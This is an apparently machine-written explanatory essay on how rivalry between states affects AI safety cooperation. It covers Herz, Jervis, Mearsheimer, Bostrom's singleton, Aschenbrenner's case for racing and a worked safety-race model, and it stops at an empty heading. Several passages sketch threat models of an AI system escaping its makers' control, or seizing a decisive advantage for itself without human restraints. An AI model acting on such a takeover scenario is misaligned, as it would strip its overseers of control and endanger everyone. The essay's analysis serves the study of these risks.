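# Rivalry between states, AI safety cooperation, and the defensive case for building a singleton

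## What are a security dilemma, a decisive advantage and a singleton?

Rivalry between states bears on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because the two countries that lead the field, the United States and China, are also military competitors with nuclear weapons. Both have reason to want careful development and to fear what the other might do with a more capable system. Scholars who study the problem draw on two bodies of work. The first is a 1950s theory from international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states behave towards one another, about why states that want only to be left alone still arm against each other. The second is a more recent set of ideas from the philosophy of technology about machines far more capable than people, and about what would happen to world order if only one party had such a machine.

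### The security dilemma

In international relations, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements. The term does not imply disorder. A state under attack has no police to call, so it must rely on its own forces and on any allies it has, who may not come.

John Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side without a higher authority have to worry about being attacked, subjected or annihilated, so they acquire power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst, which gives the first group a new reason to worry. The cycle can occur even if no group is an aggressor, and it has no natural stopping point because nobody in such a world can ever feel entirely safe. Herz had in mind the new standoff between two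 blocs with atomic bombs, but he considered it an extreme case of a problem as old as human societies.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at about the same time, and he emphasised what people can know of each other's minds. You know that you mean your neighbour no harm, but in a passage that E-International Relations quotes, Butterfield concludes that your neighbour "can never have the same assurance of your intentions that you have". The trap is hard to escape because you forget this and so mistake his precautions for hostility. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion.

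That seems too strong, since rivals have sometimes reached agreements that made both safer. A theory of the security dilemma therefore has to explain why it is more severe at some times than at others, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), tries to do so. It gives the standard definition: many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a window protect a house without endangering others, but a navy can threaten other states. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet that could do this could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British objected that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to invasion by the German army, whereas a British victory at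 sea would not bring British troops nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but thinks the British overlooked the threat their own fleet already posed to Germany.

Jervis makes two further points that matter a good deal for AI. First, leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a state that is sure of its rival's present goodwill has to consider the rival's next government. Second, the strongest driver of the dilemma is fear of exploitation, meaning fear of what a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could not survive a single betrayal will tend to act on the first ambiguous sign, whereas a less vulnerable state can wait and see.

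### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis traced the severity of the security dilemma to two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance depends partly on whether it costs more or less than a dollar to offset a dollar of the rival's attacking forces, and partly on whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the rival's attack. If defence is cheaper than attack, each round of arming calls for a smaller response than the last, and the arms race levels off. If the first strike decides the war, a crisis becomes dangerous even when neither government wants to fight.

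Governments' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can do as much damage as the balance itself. Before 1914 most European decision makers expected a short war that the attacker would win, and they armed, formed alliances and mobilised accordingly. They learned too late that trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage.

The second variable is whether an observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If so, peaceful states can recognise one another, they get warning when another state prepares to attack, and a ban on offensive weapons is an obvious treaty to sign. Fixed forts, for example, are clearly defensive. Most weapons are harder to classify, and the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga objected between the wars that the label depends on which end of the weapon you are looking at. John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied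 that many cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred, and Jervis mostly agrees with him.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction between offense and defense. When peace between two states depends on each being able to destroy the other's cities in retaliation, anything that protects cities becomes offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack.

Putting the two variables together, Jervis obtained four possible worlds.

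| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: no state can protect itself without menacing others, and peaceful states behave like aggressors | The dilemma operates, but peaceful states may find security policies compatible with one another |
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look different** | No security dilemma, though aggression remains possible; peaceful states can act differently from aggressors and get warning | Doubly stable |

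Most of history, he thought, comes closest to the top right of this table. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left.

### Where AI falls

Experts disagree about how AI will affect the offence-defence balance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to think it will favour the attacker. AI might help to invent new biological weapons, find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence, which counts as an offensive weapon by the reversal just described. The paper also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligent machine would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. No one can settle the matter yet, because it depends on systems that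 do not exist. But the lesson of 1914 still applies, and Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

The second variable is clearer for AI, and worrying, because peaceful and defensive uses are hard to distinguish from offensive ones. The same chips can train a model for drug discovery or for weapons design. A system that finds software flaws works equally well for defenders who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. Rendall and colleagues also observe that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and the available measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

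*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues instead that a state project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would stand apart from the rest of the economy. Even if that is right, an observer could tell that a rival was building such a system but not whether the rival wanted it for protection or for conquest, and Jervis's distinction depends on that. The premise is also less clear than it was in 2024. AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering, so a product that companies sell to ordinary programmers is also a tool for building the next system. AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, though whether it belongs on the left or the right remains open.

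### Two kinds of realism

Realists in international relations assume that states exist in anarchy and mainly seek their own survival. They disagree about how much power a state needs to survive.

Defensive realism, which goes back to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), holds that states seek enough power to survive, and that seeking dominance usually backfires because other states combine against whoever tries. Jervis notes that a common interest in preventing domination binds a coalition strongly, although three coalitions against Napoleon fell apart before one succeeded. On this view, a prudent state stops when it has enough power. Katzke and Futerman use defensive realism to model the states in an AI race because those who want the United States to race justify it as a way to keep an adversary from gaining the advantage, not as a bid for expansion.

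John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism holds that states seek as much power as they can get, because dominance is the surest way to survive. Much of the argument rests on uncertainty. According to E-International Relations' *Can the Security Dilemma Ever be Escaped?*, Mearsheimer holds that uncertainty about other states' intentions is absolute, and that even intentions known for certain could change at any time. A state with enough power today may therefore have too little in ten years. Mearsheimer's states are motivated by survival rather than greed, as Waltz's are, but the two theorists disagree about whether a bid for dominance helps a state survive. A technology that changed the odds of such a bid succeeding would also change that disagreement.

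### Superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. ASI remains a theoretical possibility, but it already matters to strategists because AI systems could help to design better AI systems, which could then do the same, turning a small lead into a very large one before anyone else can react.

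In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. A holder can have this advantage without wanting to dominate.

This is a demanding standard, and it is not obvious that ASI would meet it. Katzke and Futerman, who write more narrowly about a decisive military advantage, set two conditions. First, ASI would have to increase military capability extremely rapidly or discontinuously, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects or intervene in time to stop it. Second, it would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation. If AI instead spreads through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country may grow richer and stronger without ever being able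 to dictate to the others.

Where both conditions hold, however, the security dilemma takes its most extreme form. The first strong system decides the contest, and a state that misplaces its trust loses its sovereignty, which Jervis calls the ultimate cost. Similar reasoning appeared in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates of the programme answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

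All this assumes that whoever builds the system controls it. Loss of control is an outcome in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. Rendall and colleagues are more concerned about a system that harms people as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for instance by consuming resources they need, than about a hostile one. If a state lost control of its system, the system might have a decisive advantage over every army in the world, including that state's own.

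### Singletons

If somebody used a decisive advantage and made it permanent, the result would be one example of a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

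A singleton could be a dictator, a machine, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself because its followers treated one another better than they treated others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also counts a strong set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement, so a treaty order could be a singleton. An ordinary arms-control treaty would not be one, because a party can break it or withdraw. To be a singleton, a treaty would need institutions strong enough to stop any member, including the most powerful, from doing so. A singleton could also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and control only a few background conditions, so it need not be uniform or intrusive.

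A decisive strategic advantage does not always lead to a singleton, because its holder may decline to use it. A singleton can also arise by consent, without anyone having had such an advantage. Bostrom suggests that a catastrophic war could build support for one, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Rivals worry about a more direct route to a singleton, in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI uses it to keep everyone else from catching up.

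Bostrom considers singletons neither good nor bad in themselves. A singleton can solve coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that independent states might not. But if it went bad, the whole world would suffer, and there would be no neighbouring states to attract its people, overtake it or show it a better way to govern. It might also last forever. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and cites the growth of political units from bands to nation states. That trend is equally compatible with several large powers that never merge.

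### The two claims

A singleton would end anarchy, and with it the security dilemma between states. This appeals to a frightened government if it would be the one in charge, but the others would find that intolerable. Two claims about AI follow from this predicament. The first is that intense rivalry between states makes cooperation on the safety of advanced AI less likely. The second is that fear may lead a state that does not want to rule anyone to build a system able to dominate all others.

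Neither claim entails the other. Hostile states might fail to agree and still decline to build such a system, if they thought it too dangerous to its owner. But where both claims are true, the two problems reinforce each other. A government that deeply distrusts its rival will either refuse to sign an agreement or sign one without believing in it. Either way, it has to assume that the rival's work continues, which strengthens the case for building the system first. Its own programme then gives the rival good reason for the same suspicion.

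## How could a state that wants only to survive end up seeking dominance?

Some argue that a frightened state that wants only to be left alone might build a system able to dominate all others. This claim needs some defence, because wanting to be left alone and wanting to rule everybody seem like opposites. The argument is that, given a few assumptions about the technology, a state could seek dominance out of fear, as a means of staying alive, without becoming greedy. Its proponents rarely separate the steps, which are roughly as follows.

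1. No authority above states protects them.
2. A state cannot know its rivals' intentions, and those intentions may change.
3. The first state to build ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. That advantage expires unless its holder locks it in.
5. The state that builds ASI can control it.

The first two premises are much older than computers. On their own, they give a state that nobody protects, and that cannot be sure what its neighbours intend, a reason to keep up with them. They do not yet give it a reason to get ahead, because a state about as strong as its rivals can usually defend itself or make an attack too damaging for the attacker. Two rival states can both follow a policy of not falling behind.

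Under Premise 3, this rule becomes "be first". If the first state to build ASI can dominate the rest, coming second is no longer safe, and only one state can be first. A government that had hoped only to keep level must now build ASI first or make sure that nobody builds it. An agreement that nobody builds ASI would serve it just as well, provided it could check that the others were complying.

Premise 4 gives a state that wins the race a reason to stop everyone else from finishing it. Suppose the winner is content. Its rivals keep working, and before long one of them will have a comparable system. Because of premise 2, the winner cannot know what that rival will do with it. The winner would then be about as insecure as it was before the race, with far worse weapons in the world. It can avoid this by preventing the rival from finishing. Since friendly governments can also change their minds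 or lose an election, it has some reason to prevent its allies from finishing too. A state that can keep doing this can block any threat to its supremacy, which is the beginning of a singleton.

The argument needs premise 5 from the moment ASI exists, since a state that loses control of its system has not protected itself.

Even someone who grants all five premises need not accept the conclusion. Let *r* be the chance that a state is conquered or destroyed if it lets its lead lapse, and *b* the chance if it bids for permanent dominance. A state that cares only about survival should make the bid only if *b* is smaller than *r*. Premises 3 and 5 make *b* small once the system exists, but the bid starts earlier, while rivals can still see it coming and respond. Suppose, for illustration, that letting the lead lapse carries a 10% chance of ruin and a bid carries a 30% chance. The state should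 not make the bid. If a new technology cuts the risk of a bid to 5%, the same state should now make the bid, even though its goals and its fear of its rival have not changed. When a bid is nearly safe, even mild fear is enough to justify one. Most of the disagreement among scholars is about the size of *b*.

### Mearsheimer and the limits of dominance

John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) gives the fullest defence of the first two premises. Mearsheimer makes five assumptions: the international system is anarchic; great powers have some ability to attack one another; no state can be certain of another's intentions; survival is every great power's main goal; and great powers are rational, in that they think ahead and consider how others will respond. He defines survival as keeping both a state's territory and the independence of its political order. He concludes that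 the safest state is one that dominates all the others in its system, a position he calls hegemony. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* states the corollary that a great power which fails to pursue hegemony will eventually put its survival at risk.

Several critics have noticed that Waltz, the founder of defensive realism, could accept all five assumptions, yet he reaches the opposite conclusion. The assumptions alone therefore can't establish whether a state that wants only to survive would seek hegemony, because they don't specify how dangerous the attempt would be.

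Mearsheimer does not expect any state to dominate the world. According to *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz* (Craig, 2025), he thinks a bid for global supremacy would be the best strategy, but the difficulty of projecting power across oceans, which he calls the "stopping power of water", has made it impossible. A great power can at most hope to dominate its own region and keep other states from dominating other regions. Mearsheimer infers that great-power competition will never end, since no state is likely to achieve global hegemony (quoted from the book in VQR, an American literary magazine).

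This practical limit applies to troops and ships. A state that could disable an enemy's forces through computer networks, or destroy its weapons without occupying its territory, would not face it. If premise 3 is true, offensive realism loses its main reason for predicting that great powers will settle for regional dominance.

Nuclear weapons are the other obstacle, and Craig argues that Mearsheimer has never settled on a view of them. Mearsheimer has called war between nuclear powers still thinkable and has sided with scholars who consider it rational to pursue nuclear superiority. He has also said that nobody in his or her right mind would start a war that could end in nuclear Armageddon. Craig thinks this inconsistency comes from the theory itself. If great powers benefit from aggression, they cannot accept a stalemate in which it means suicide, so they will look for ways around it. A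 government that reasoned like this would obviously want a technology that might find submarines and stop missiles.

Maurizio Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019) applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI. Tinnirello begins with the many calls for AI that serves all of humanity, among them Bostrom's principle that people should develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit. Offensive realism gives a reason to doubt that states would honour such a principle, since a government that suspected its rival of cheating would take a great risk by complying. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello when they write that a state with a decisive advantage in ASI could turn international anarchy into hierarchy. In Mearsheimer's theory, even the strongest state has to keep watching the others. A state at the top of a hierarchy would not have to,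 so it would gain more from dominance than any state can in Mearsheimer's theory.

### How a short lead could be decisive

The most influential recent case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of a series of essays he published after leaving OpenAI. The essay contains nearly the whole argument. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that the Party might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, but he thinks democracies would be reckless to count on it. This is premise 2, though he supports it differently from Mearsheimer. Mearsheimer applies it to all great powers, so on his reasoning the United States would also have to worry about a British lead. Aschenbrenner relies on the record of one regime, including its mass detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of freedom in Hong Kong, so a change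 in the Chinese government could in principle reduce his fear.

Aschenbrenner devotes most of the essay's strategic argument to premise 3. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition fought an Iraqi army of about the same size that had had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that vast numbers of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give as great a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. If AI improved fast enough, even a lead of a few months might be enough.

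But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a technological lead that wins a tank battle may not disarm a nuclear power, which can do terrible damage with a few surviving missiles. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction there would be. Each of these is conceivable, but the leading state would need them all to work the first time, against an enemy with every reason to prepare.

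Mateusz, a researcher writing for the group Convergence Analysis, raises a different doubt, about whether far greater power is enough to control others. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it still failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because modern states have little to gain there. The wars are better evidence, but mainly against the hope that a leader could spread its values. Preventing other countries from running large data centres is less ambitious than governing those countries, though the leader would have to keep it up indefinitely.

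Mateusz also breaks the case for racing into four claims that its advocates tend to conflate: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to make the effort worthwhile, and that trying is its best option even after rivals react. The survival argument does not need the claim that American dominance would be good, because a state acting from fear need not believe that its dominance would benefit anyone else. The claim about rivals' reactions is the essential one, since it amounts to saying that *b* is smaller than *r*.

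There is also some tension between premises 3 and 4, because premise 3 requires the leader to get far enough ahead to dominate, while premise 4 requires that the others be able to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that, with current cybersecurity, developers cannot prevent a determined state from stealing their models, and that a competitor that can steal a model and knows how to improve it may never be far behind. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is weak, calling it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and concludes that the United States must tightly secure them. One could equally conclude that no one will have a decisive lead to lock in.

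The two premises are compatible if a short lead can have enormous effects. Carl Shulman (2011) described how this might happen. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs several years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, rivals only a few months behind could be many technological generations behind. Shulman thinks a lead of many generations is much more likely to let the leader disarm nuclear rivals safely than a lead of one. Whether this could happen depends on how fast automated research would accelerate, and neither the optimists nor the sceptics have good evidence about that.

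If the gap did open, a state with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI development while building up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The interference would come first, stopping premise 4 from operating for a while and giving the state time it could use to make itself unassailable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of what the various camps expect, describes the end point as a "phase change" after which the lead actor can maintain and consolidate its advantage indefinitely. A government at this stage might still describe everything it did as defence, perhaps sincerely.

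### Stopping other people's mistakes

A government could want to stop others from building ASI even if it were certain that they meant well. A well-meaning developer can still lose control of a system, and some of the victims would be in other countries. IAPS notes that an American system that escaped control could disempower both the United States and China, which for China would be no better than American dominance.

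This protective motive replaces premise 2 with a premise about competence, and it applies to more actors than the fear of conquest does. A state that fears accidents has to worry even about a reliable ally, because the ally's engineers may be as careless as an enemy's. It also has to keep worrying after its main rival has given up, since a smaller country or a company may succeed ten years later with cheaper equipment. If one unsafe system anywhere would be a disaster everywhere, the protecting state has to be able to stop everyone permanently. This argument leads to a singleton more directly than the one based on conquest, and it may appeal more to people who would be ashamed to want power.

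Aschenbrenner combines the two motives. He thinks a two-year lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment, perhaps by six months, or shift a large share of its computing power to safety research, while a two-month lead would allow neither. The length of the lead therefore affects premise 5 as well as premise 3. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China and other adversaries non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules on safety and a ban on the spread of dangerous systems. The United States would use its lead to enforce the rules.

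Aschenbrenner says he believes strongly in pluralism and hopes that very different values will flourish after the race. Yet if no state could leave the arrangement that followed the race or build a rival system, that arrangement would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, with Washington at the top. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which in his account rested on American military power. But by the time states negotiated that regime in the 1960s, the American monopoly had long since ended and there were five nuclear powers. The regime is a precedent for several powers agreeing to keep a weapon from other states, rather than for one state supervising all the rest.

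A government acting on the protective motive must believe that it can control its own system and that others cannot control theirs. Any government can persuade itself of this. Two states that each wanted only to save the world from the other's carelessness would therefore have as much reason to race as two would-be conquerors, and racing would make them both more careless.

### The American nuclear monopoly

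The closest thing to a test of the argument is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bostrom discusses this period in *Superintelligence* to ask whether a frontrunner would use a decisive advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article that draws heavily on his chapter, describes two options Americans debated at the time. One was to build up the arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union and, if necessary, strike first to destroy its ability to make a bomb. The other was to use the monopoly as leverage to create a world authority over atomic weapons, and the United States tried a version of this with the Baruch Plan of 1946.

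The first course would have been a preventive attack, one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Bertrand Russell, the socialist philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, at times favoured preventive war, and so did John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory who stood well to the right of him. Russell was a British socialist, so the survival argument explains his position better than a desire for American empire does. He and von Neumann could see that the monopoly would end, and an intelligent person with no desire for conquest could conclude that it was better to fight before it did.

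They were right that the monopoly would end. The Soviet Union tested a bomb after four years, with help from espionage. Premises 1 and 2 held, and premise 5 posed no difficulty, since an atomic bomb has no aims of its own. Yet the United States let its lead lapse. If the five premises were sufficient, it should have tried harder to keep that lead.

Readers disagreed about whether the American advantage was decisive in the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing its few bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a very large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that ruining a few cities might simply have provoked it to overrun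 the rest of Europe. These are the opinions of amateurs, not historians' findings, but the second is hard to dismiss. If it is correct, premise 3 was false in 1945, a bid for dominance would have been very dangerous, and even a state that cared only about survival could be expected to show the restraint that the United States did.

Dialogue Review's reasons for that restraint go beyond survival, however. Bombing some 20 Soviet cities would have done incalculable human and moral harm and been hugely expensive, and the public might not have supported it. A state that wanted only to survive would not have cared about Soviet deaths as such, but the United States did, or at least enough Americans did. The state in the argument is therefore simpler than the one that held the monopoly.

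Later events also count against Russell and von Neumann. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly and was not conquered, and the two superpowers never fought each other directly. The danger of letting the lead lapse seems to have been smaller than the advocates of preventive war believed. Aschenbrenner would say that the world was lucky, and he may be right, since one run of history cannot show how large the risk was.

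Bostrom asks more generally what makes human frontrunners hold back. Dialogue Review reports three of his answers. First, people dislike staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk their whole territory to enlarge it by a tenth. Second, human organisations must worry about their own members. A faction with 60% support may be strong enough to subdue the other 40%, but it may then split over what to do next. Third, using force brings losses. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent system acting for itself might face none of these restraints.

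If a government owned an obedient system, its officials would be as cautious as officials are now, but their caution would not necessarily favour restraint. Aversion to gambling holds people back when they have a safe alternative. A government that believed premises 2, 3 and 4 would think it was gambling with its survival whatever it did, and might well prefer to gamble on moving first. The worry about internal splits would weaken if machines replaced soldiers and police. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that dictators would no longer have to fear coups if a robotic army obeyed them perfectly.

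The greatest change would be in how much harm a state must do to disarm its rivals. Dialogue Review imagines a state that could disarm every other country by flipping a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. In 1945, the horror of attacking helped protect other countries, and such a switch would remove that protection. Decent people in government who would have refused to burn Soviet cities might think it irresponsible not to flip the switch. The restraint of the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about what a state would do with ASI, if ASI were anything like this. If ASI offered only a somewhat better chance of winning a terrible war, the old restraints would still apply.

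### Would other states let it happen?

Waltz and other defensive realists object that states combine against any state that seeks dominance. The historical record mostly supports them. Of the five bids for regional hegemony that Mearsheimer discusses, four ended in disaster: Napoleon's France, Germany under Wilhelm II, Germany under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. Only the United States succeeded, in a hemisphere where its neighbours were weak. This record suggests that trying to become a hegemon is usually unwise. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner has objected that Mearsheimer slides from the claim that it would be good to *be* a hegemon, which few would dispute, to the claim that it is sensible to *try* to become one.

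Mearsheimer has a good answer to Waltz, up to a point. He says that Waltz describes how great powers ought to behave, and that from Napoleon to Hitler they kept starting wars that Waltz must dismiss as foolish. This answer is less useful to an adviser who wants to know whether to race. But the claim is that fear *may lead* a state to build a dominating system, and proving that this would be unwise does not refute the claim. Governments have tried to dominate before, in conditions less favorable than those ASI might create.

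Balancing also depends on circumstances. The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book, explains that defensive realists expect states to stop well short of hegemony if geography, technology or social organisation favours the defence. If ASI gave the attacker an overwhelming advantage, defensive realists would no longer have this reason to expect restraint. Balancing also takes time. The coalitions against Napoleon had years to fail and regroup, but a coalition that formed after one state had gained a decisive advantage would be too late. Rivals who understood this would act earlier. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that the leaders of Russia and China would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent. The opposition that Waltz expects would then arrive while the leader was still vulnerable, though the leader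 might or might not come through it safely.

Waltz's other reply concerns nuclear weapons, which he thought made their owners secure easily. A state that can destroy any invader has no need to dominate anyone. Craig finds support for this in the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union had the world's largest army and a massive nuclear arsenal, yet its leaders gave up the contest in 1991 without a fight. Mearsheimer attributes this to economic decline, which fits badly with his view that the economy matters only as a source of military power. Craig's explanation is that Moscow could accept losing because its successor state would keep enough warheads to deter a conquest. If so, a state that wants only to survive can sometimes accept second place. But according to premise 3, ASI would take away that deterrent, so Waltz's reply works against the argument only as long as premise 3 is in doubt.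 There is considerable doubt about premise 3, and to that extent a government with a secure arsenal has less reason to panic.

### Who is the state?

All five premises treat the state as a single person who fears, plans and decides. Gowan says that realist theories of this kind treat states like billiard balls, whose insides an analyst can ignore. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, praised Mearsheimer's book as "a major theoretical advance" but did not think its pessimism was fully justified. He complained that, by concentrating on the contest for power among great powers, Mearsheimer gives "short shrift" to much else in international politics, including institutions and domestic politics, or omits it entirely.

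Economists who study how governments fail argue that the people who run a state have interests of their own and often pursue them at the public's expense. A president may care more about the next election, or a general about the budget, than about the balance of power in twenty years.

This criticism complicates the argument but doesn't make its conclusion much less likely. Domestic politics can restrain a frontrunner, as the likely public reaction to a nuclear first strike probably did in the 1940s. But it can also produce a bid for dominance that a state concerned only with survival would avoid, because the officials and companies involved would gain power if it succeeded, while the harm from failure would fall on everybody. They would have a strong incentive to present the project as a matter of survival, and some would believe it. Mateusz warns that a race could concentrate power in a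 small group, the government and its allied developers, and erode the democracy it was supposed to protect.

The single-actor assumption is even harder to defend for AI than it was for the bomb. The American government built and owned the first atomic weapons, but private companies build the leading American AI systems, and a company with a decisive lead would have its own views about who should use that lead and for what. Premise 5 is that the state can control what it builds. If a company is the builder, the state must also be able to control the company, and a government that doubted this would have another reason to take over the project.

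## Why does hostility between states lead them to take more risk with AI?

Keeping a powerful AI system under control takes people and computers that could otherwise be making it more capable. A state in a hurry will put less effort into control, and how much less depends partly on how badly it wants its rival not to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to put this connection into a mathematical model, and most researchers who have since modeled AI races have extended that model or disputed it.

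### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so adding safety slows a team by an equal amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because their AIs never run.

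A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The word "enmity" is a little misleading because it suggests hatred. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that *e* can be high either because the states are already bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would endanger the loser. A government with no ill will toward its rival can therefore have a high *e* if it believes that the first state to build ASI could dominate the rest.

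The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest the teams might reach it gradually. One team trims its precautions slightly, another trims in response, and so on until no team would gain by trimming further.

Suppose a leader has a capability of 1, a laggard has 0.8, and both know this. Start with low enmity, *e* = 0.25. If the leader takes every precaution, its score is 0, and the laggard can beat it by setting its own safety just below 0.8. The laggard would then get about 0.8, compared with 0.75 if the leader succeeded. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.8. The laggard could then win only by setting its safety below 0.6, which would get it less than the 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75) it gets by letting the leader win. With the leader's safety at 0.8, the chance of disaster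 is 20%.

If enmity rises to 1 and nothing else changes, the laggard gets nothing from the leader's success, however safe, so it will keep undercutting the leader on safety as long as it has precautions left to give up. The leader is secure only when its own safety has dropped to 0.2, because a laggard with no precautions can then do no better than tie. At that level of safety, the chance of disaster is 80%.

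| | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's safety level** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Chance of disaster** | 20% | 80% |
| **Leader's expected payoff** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Laggard's expected payoff** | 0.6 | 0 |

In general, if Δ is the leader's lead in capability, the leader's safety level *s* is Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1. The laggard can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, which is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ exceeds *s*(1 − *e*), the value to the laggard of letting the leader win. That is true whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader has to lower its safety level to Δ/*e*. The leader wins the race at both levels of enmity, but winning is worth far less to the leader when the laggard is desperate.

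In the same example, hostility makes an agreement on safety harder to reach and keep. Suppose both teams promise to take full precautions. The leader would then win safely, and the laggard would get 1 − *e*. A laggard that broke its promise would get almost 0.8, so cheating gains it about 0.05 at an enmity of 0.25 and about 0.8 at an enmity of 1. At an enmity of 1, the laggard also has no reason to want the agreement, since it gets 0 with or without one. Armstrong and colleagues mention that friendlier teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium, though their model includes no such agreement. They recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

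### Skill, numbers and secrecy

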